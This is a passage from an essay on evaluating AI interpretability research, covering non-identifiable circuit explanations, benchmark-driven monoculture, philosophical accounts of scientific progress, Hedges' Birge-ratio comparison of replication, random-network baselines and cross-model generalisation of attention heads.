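| Change nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disable both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disable b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general way to describe this situation. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation that are allowed, and a measure of error. An explanation's quality then depends on its risk:

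risk = average error of the explanation's answers to the chosen questions

If the questions are all four experiments, the first two explanations each have a risk of 1/4 and the third has a risk of 0. If the questions are only the first two experiments, all three explanations have a risk of 0. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, not counting differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. An explanation with a risk of 0 can be ruled out by adding questions but not by dropping them.

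More questions don't always help distinguish between explanations. If a benchmark accepts only circuits with one component, the first two explanations still tie on all four experiments. Each circuit reproduces the network's output when the other component is disabled, so both get full marks on a test of faithfulness.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens in trained networks too. They searched exhaustively through explanations of toy models and found many that were incompatible with each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many remained even among faithful circuits that were as small as possible. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, but the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that such models have similar redundancy.

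Even with these results, which explanations do best is a matter of fact rather than taste once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure. The choice of questions depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour has to know about both a and b, while someone who wants to know how the network can produce it may need only one. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm also need identifiability, because without it they can't determine from their evidence which algorithm it is.

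A leaderboard could accommodate multiple good explanations if it gave credit for finding all of them. Organisers might build a network with two known routes to the same answer and give full marks only to entrants who report both. InterpBench does roughly the opposite, because it trains its networks in a way that discourages a second route.

### Benchmarks and monoculture

Koch and Peterson's main complaint is that benchmarks turned AI research into a monoculture that was very productive but had lost its variety. Researchers gave up explainability, theoretical consistency, parsimony and efficiency as goals because benchmarks measured only predictive accuracy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their finding that boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. It also quotes their explanation that, when only record scores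 bring prestige, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

Some of the neglected methods still worked. When Pollet and McDermott compared a decade of models on hospital records, gradient-boosted trees performed best in every group of tasks.

*Position* (2026) makes the more radical proposal that researchers judge machine learning papers by their ideas and design experiments to test those ideas. This would bring back something like organic evaluation, and the proposal's supporters would have to explain why it would not also bring back the quarrels of the 1970s and 1980s.

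Koch and Peterson attribute the rise of deep learning largely to cheap computing power, large datasets and spending by big technology companies, so they do not blame benchmarks alone for the narrowing of machine learning. Interpretability also narrowed without an official benchmark, when much of the field turned to SAEs in 2024 and competed on an informal trade-off curve. AxBench then widened the competition by including prompting, fine-tuning and averaging.

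A benchmark is less likely to narrow a field if it tests for a result and leaves the choice of method open. MIB's circuit track doesn't leave it open, because every entry must rank the model's parts. Having many benchmarks wouldn't prevent narrowing if the same kind of method won all of them, which is roughly what happened with deep learning.

### Knowledge, understanding and lost explanations

Philosophers disagree about what scientific progress consists of, and two of their theories bear on what a benchmark should measure. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which excludes beliefs that are true only by luck. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses by increasing understanding, by which he means the ability to explain or predict things correctly.

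The theories differ on when Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, counted as progress. Einstein relied on the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, which still lacked conclusive evidence. On Dellsén's account the explanation was progress immediately, but on Bird's the progress came later, when the evidence did.

Suppose a method finds the correct circuit in a language model but would have found an equally convincing one in a network with random weights. On Bird's account this is not progress, because the method got the right answer by luck. On Dellsén's account it could count as progress. The difference between the two accounts matters little in practice, since nobody can tell which circuits were found by luck without testing them.

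Dellsén's theory matters more for catalogues. A researcher with a million accurate labels for SAE features knows a great deal, but has gained little understanding if the labels don't help anyone explain or predict what the model does. Similarly, a record benchmark score adds to our knowledge of methods, but someone still has to use the winning method to learn about networks.

A science can make progress without retaining all its explanations. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn pointed out that a new theory can fail to explain things that the old one explained. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contained phlogiston, a substance that burning releases, and this explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen gave up that explanation without a comparable replacement, but few people would say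 that chemistry went backwards. We therefore shouldn't count every withdrawn explanation in interpretability as a failure.

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared achievements that give a scientific community its problems and examples of how to solve them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to two schools. The intrinsic school holds that people can explain only models designed for the purpose, while the post-hoc school holds that people can explain ordinary models after training. A benchmark usually belongs to one school. MIB gives every entrant the same four trained models, so researchers can't enter a more transparent model of their own. A rising score on MIB can show progress within the post-hoc school, but not that the school is right.

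### Whether repeated studies agree

A field can also measure how well its results accumulate by checking whether people who study the same thing get the same answer, which requires no leaderboard. Hedges calls this empirical cumulativeness in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987). He separates it from theoretical cumulativeness, in which later work extends and unifies earlier work, because judgements about theory are bound to be rather subjective.

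Hedges used a measure that the physicist Raymond Birge had introduced:

chi-squared = sum of ((result − weighted mean) / standard error)² over all studies

Birge ratio = chi-squared / degrees of freedom

For a simple average, the degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus one. The weighted mean gives more weight to more precise studies. If the studies differ only as much as expected from their standard errors, the ratio is about 1. A higher ratio means they disagree.

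Suppose three laboratories disable the same attention head and find that a model's accuracy falls by 10, 14 and 18 points, each with a standard error of 2. The mean is 14, so the results are 2, 0 and 2 standard errors from it. Chi-squared is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and dividing it by the two degrees of freedom gives a Birge ratio of 4. If the standard errors were 4 instead, the same results would give a ratio of 1.

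Hedges calculated the ratio of chi-squared to degrees of freedom for 13 reviews of the masses and lifetimes of subatomic particles and for 13 reviews in psychology and education, on subjects such as the effects of school desegregation. For the lifetime of the muon, ten studies had a chi-squared of 29.496 with 9 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 3.28.

| | Physics | Social science |
|---|---|---|
| Average Birge ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
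| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Studies left out in a second analysis | 34% | 4.3% |
| Average Birge ratio after leaving them out | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Reviews that still had significant disagreement | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The physicists who compiled the reviews had left out studies for reasons such as preliminary data, missing standard errors or results that conflicted with the others. For the social sciences, Hedges removed outliers by a fixed rule.

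The near tie doesn't show that psychology is as advanced as physics, because the ratio compares disagreements with the errors that researchers report, so a field with large errors can look consistent. Measurements in physics are usually far more precise. Hedges also did not choose the reviews at random, and he favoured social science reviews that used rigorous methods. In six of those 13, the ratio may be lower because the analysis allowed for expected differences between groups of studies, such as those between younger and older subjects. He presented the comparison as an illustration, not a final result.

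He also says that when experiments disagree modestly with a theory, physicists trust the theory and look for a flaw in the experiments instead of proposing a new theory each time. Interpretability has few theories secure enough to trust in this way. When two methods find different circuits, researchers can't tell whether one method is faulty or the network has both circuits.

Nobody can calculate a Birge ratio for most interpretability findings, because the ratio requires several studies that measure the same quantity and report standard errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers usually report a single number for how often swapping activations has the predicted effect, the kind of score in MIB's second track. It recommends reporting uncertainty, sharing the data recorded from models and combining results across studies, as medical researchers do.

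### Random networks and other models

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

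The interpretability version uses a copy of BERT with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether each review was positive, at least before correction for the number of tests, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is possible because a random network still passes on information about which words a text contains, and a probe can use it.

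The remedy is to apply the same method to both the trained network and several random ones:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The comparison also shows how much of a result comes from training. If a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and 70% on random ones, training accounts for 10 points of its accuracy, not the full 30 points above guessing.

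Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test for saliency maps works on the same principle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of practical usefulness also needs such a comparison, because a method could do well on it for reasons unrelated to its explanation. In a steering benchmark, for example, organisers could test whether a random change of the same size works as well.

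A finding that passes this test may still hold for only one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. An attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 1 in layer 3" doesn't identify the matching head in another model. Trott suggests comparing what the components do, when they appear during training, roughly how deep they are, how they connect to other components, and what geometric form they take in the model's weights.

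Trott tested two of these with 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. A head's score is the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the one before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. He measured the score at 16 points during training in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each.

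The heads emerged in all the models after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models the heads appeared somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' depth varied more from model to model.

The result is encouraging, but the models had the same basic design and training data, and the behaviour is one of the simplest an attention head can have. Also, the score measures where a head attends, which doesn't prove what the model uses that head for.

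### What a benchmark could include

| Test | Could a benchmark include it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting unseen interventions | Yes | Choosing interventions that separate rival explanations |
| Beating random networks | Yes | Deciding what to randomise |
| Holding across models | Partly | Deciding which models to include and what counts as the same mechanism |
| Agreement between repeated studies | Partly | Getting independent groups to study the same question |
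| Use by later researchers | No | It takes years and depends on what they choose to study |
| Understanding | Only through proxies | People disagree about what it is |

Predicting the effects of unseen interventions is the best candidate for a benchmark, because it scores explanations while keeping the hidden test data of the common task framework. Entrants would submit an explanation precise enough for a computer to derive predictions from it. The organisers would then disable or replace parts of the network in ways they had kept secret, and count the correct predictions. They would need a baseline, because if 90 of 100 interventions left the model's answer unchanged, someone who always predicted "no change" would score 90% without explaining anything.

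Organisers could easily add random networks, since they could run every submitted method on them automatically. They could also keep some models secret until the deadline so that entrants could not tune their methods to them. This would show whether a method works on other models of the kinds the organisers chose, but researchers have not agreed on which models would form a representative sample.

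Agreement between studies is harder to build into a benchmark. Organisers should rerun a method with different seeds and data, but this shows only the variation within that method. Hedges compared experiments by separate groups, which were less likely to make the same mistakes. A benchmark can encourage such studies by publishing a shared question and requiring error estimates, but another group still has to repeat the work.

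Showing that a benchmark's task is the wrong one can't improve anyone's score on that benchmark. If researchers had competed to find the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong on the microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied, scores could have risen every year without anyone learning that the chip contains an adder. Cammarata looked again at the cat-and-car neuron without being prompted by a leaderboard.
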